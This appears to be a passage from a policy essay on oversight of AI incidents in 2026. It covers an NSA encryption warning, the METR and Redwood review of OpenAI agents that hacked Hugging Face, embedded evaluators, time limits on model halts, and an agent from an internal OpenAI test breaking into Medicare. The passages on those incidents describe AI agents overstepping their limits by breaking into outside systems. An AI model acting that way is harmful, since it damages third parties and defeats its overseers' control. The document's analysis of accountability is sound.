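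False alarms are hard to recognize even afterwards, because a danger may fail to appear when people heed the warning. One case from December 2026 is unresolved. The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others urged organizations to quickly adopt newer forms of encryption. But the NSA and two other government offices said in a second statement that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

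The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. But the officials and companies published no details, so nobody outside the briefings could tell whether that was the intended meaning. Secrecy was probably justified, as details of a flaw in encryption would help attackers. In such cases, a panel and a tribunal should see the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supports the alarm. Here a false alarm would do fairly little harm, because stronger encryption is worth having anyway. Telling hospitals to switch off their AI systems would require much better evidence.

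The outside investigation at OpenAI shows how a review can become too narrow without anyone acting in bad faith. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. That left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which bear most directly on whether the company could have prevented the attack. The investigators disclosed this limit, and Greenblatt's summary says that OpenAI defined the period. They also said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI described the earlier alerts in its own report, but a less candid company could have used the same arrangement to hide them.

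The Australian committee recommended embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI laboratories, who could examine any period they chose. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to see risks as its staff do. Critics suspected that influenza specialists had come to share the views of drug companies in this way. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce this danger, but some expertise would be lost.

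A halt is less likely than a WHO alert to continue indefinitely. Few people had a strong reason to challenge the polio recommendations when they outlasted their legal limit, but a company losing money every day would have one. A halt is more likely to end too soon. The suggested limit for halting a whole model is shorter, at 48 hours. If the head had halted OpenAI's research model on 20 July, the order would have lapsed on 22 July without a council vote, and a first 30-day extension would have run out on 21 August. The full reports came out on 26 August, so the council would have had to vote on a second extension before it could read them, unless the tribunal had ordered OpenAI to hand over its findings early. The short deadline would have given OpenAI a good reason to hand them over, since it would want the halt lifted.

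Rules can do least about a refusal by a powerful state. Neither incident tested this, because OpenAI cooperated in both, although Sam Altman declined to appear at the Australian hearing and sent Kwon. If Washington had told an agency in June that a break-in at Medicare was a matter for OpenAI's lawyers, Australia could have restricted OpenAI's products. But the agent came from a test inside the company, which blocking ChatGPT in Sydney would not have stopped. Australia's leverage would have been commercial, because OpenAI wants customers and data centres there. A small country that matters less to AI companies would have had only the published refusal.
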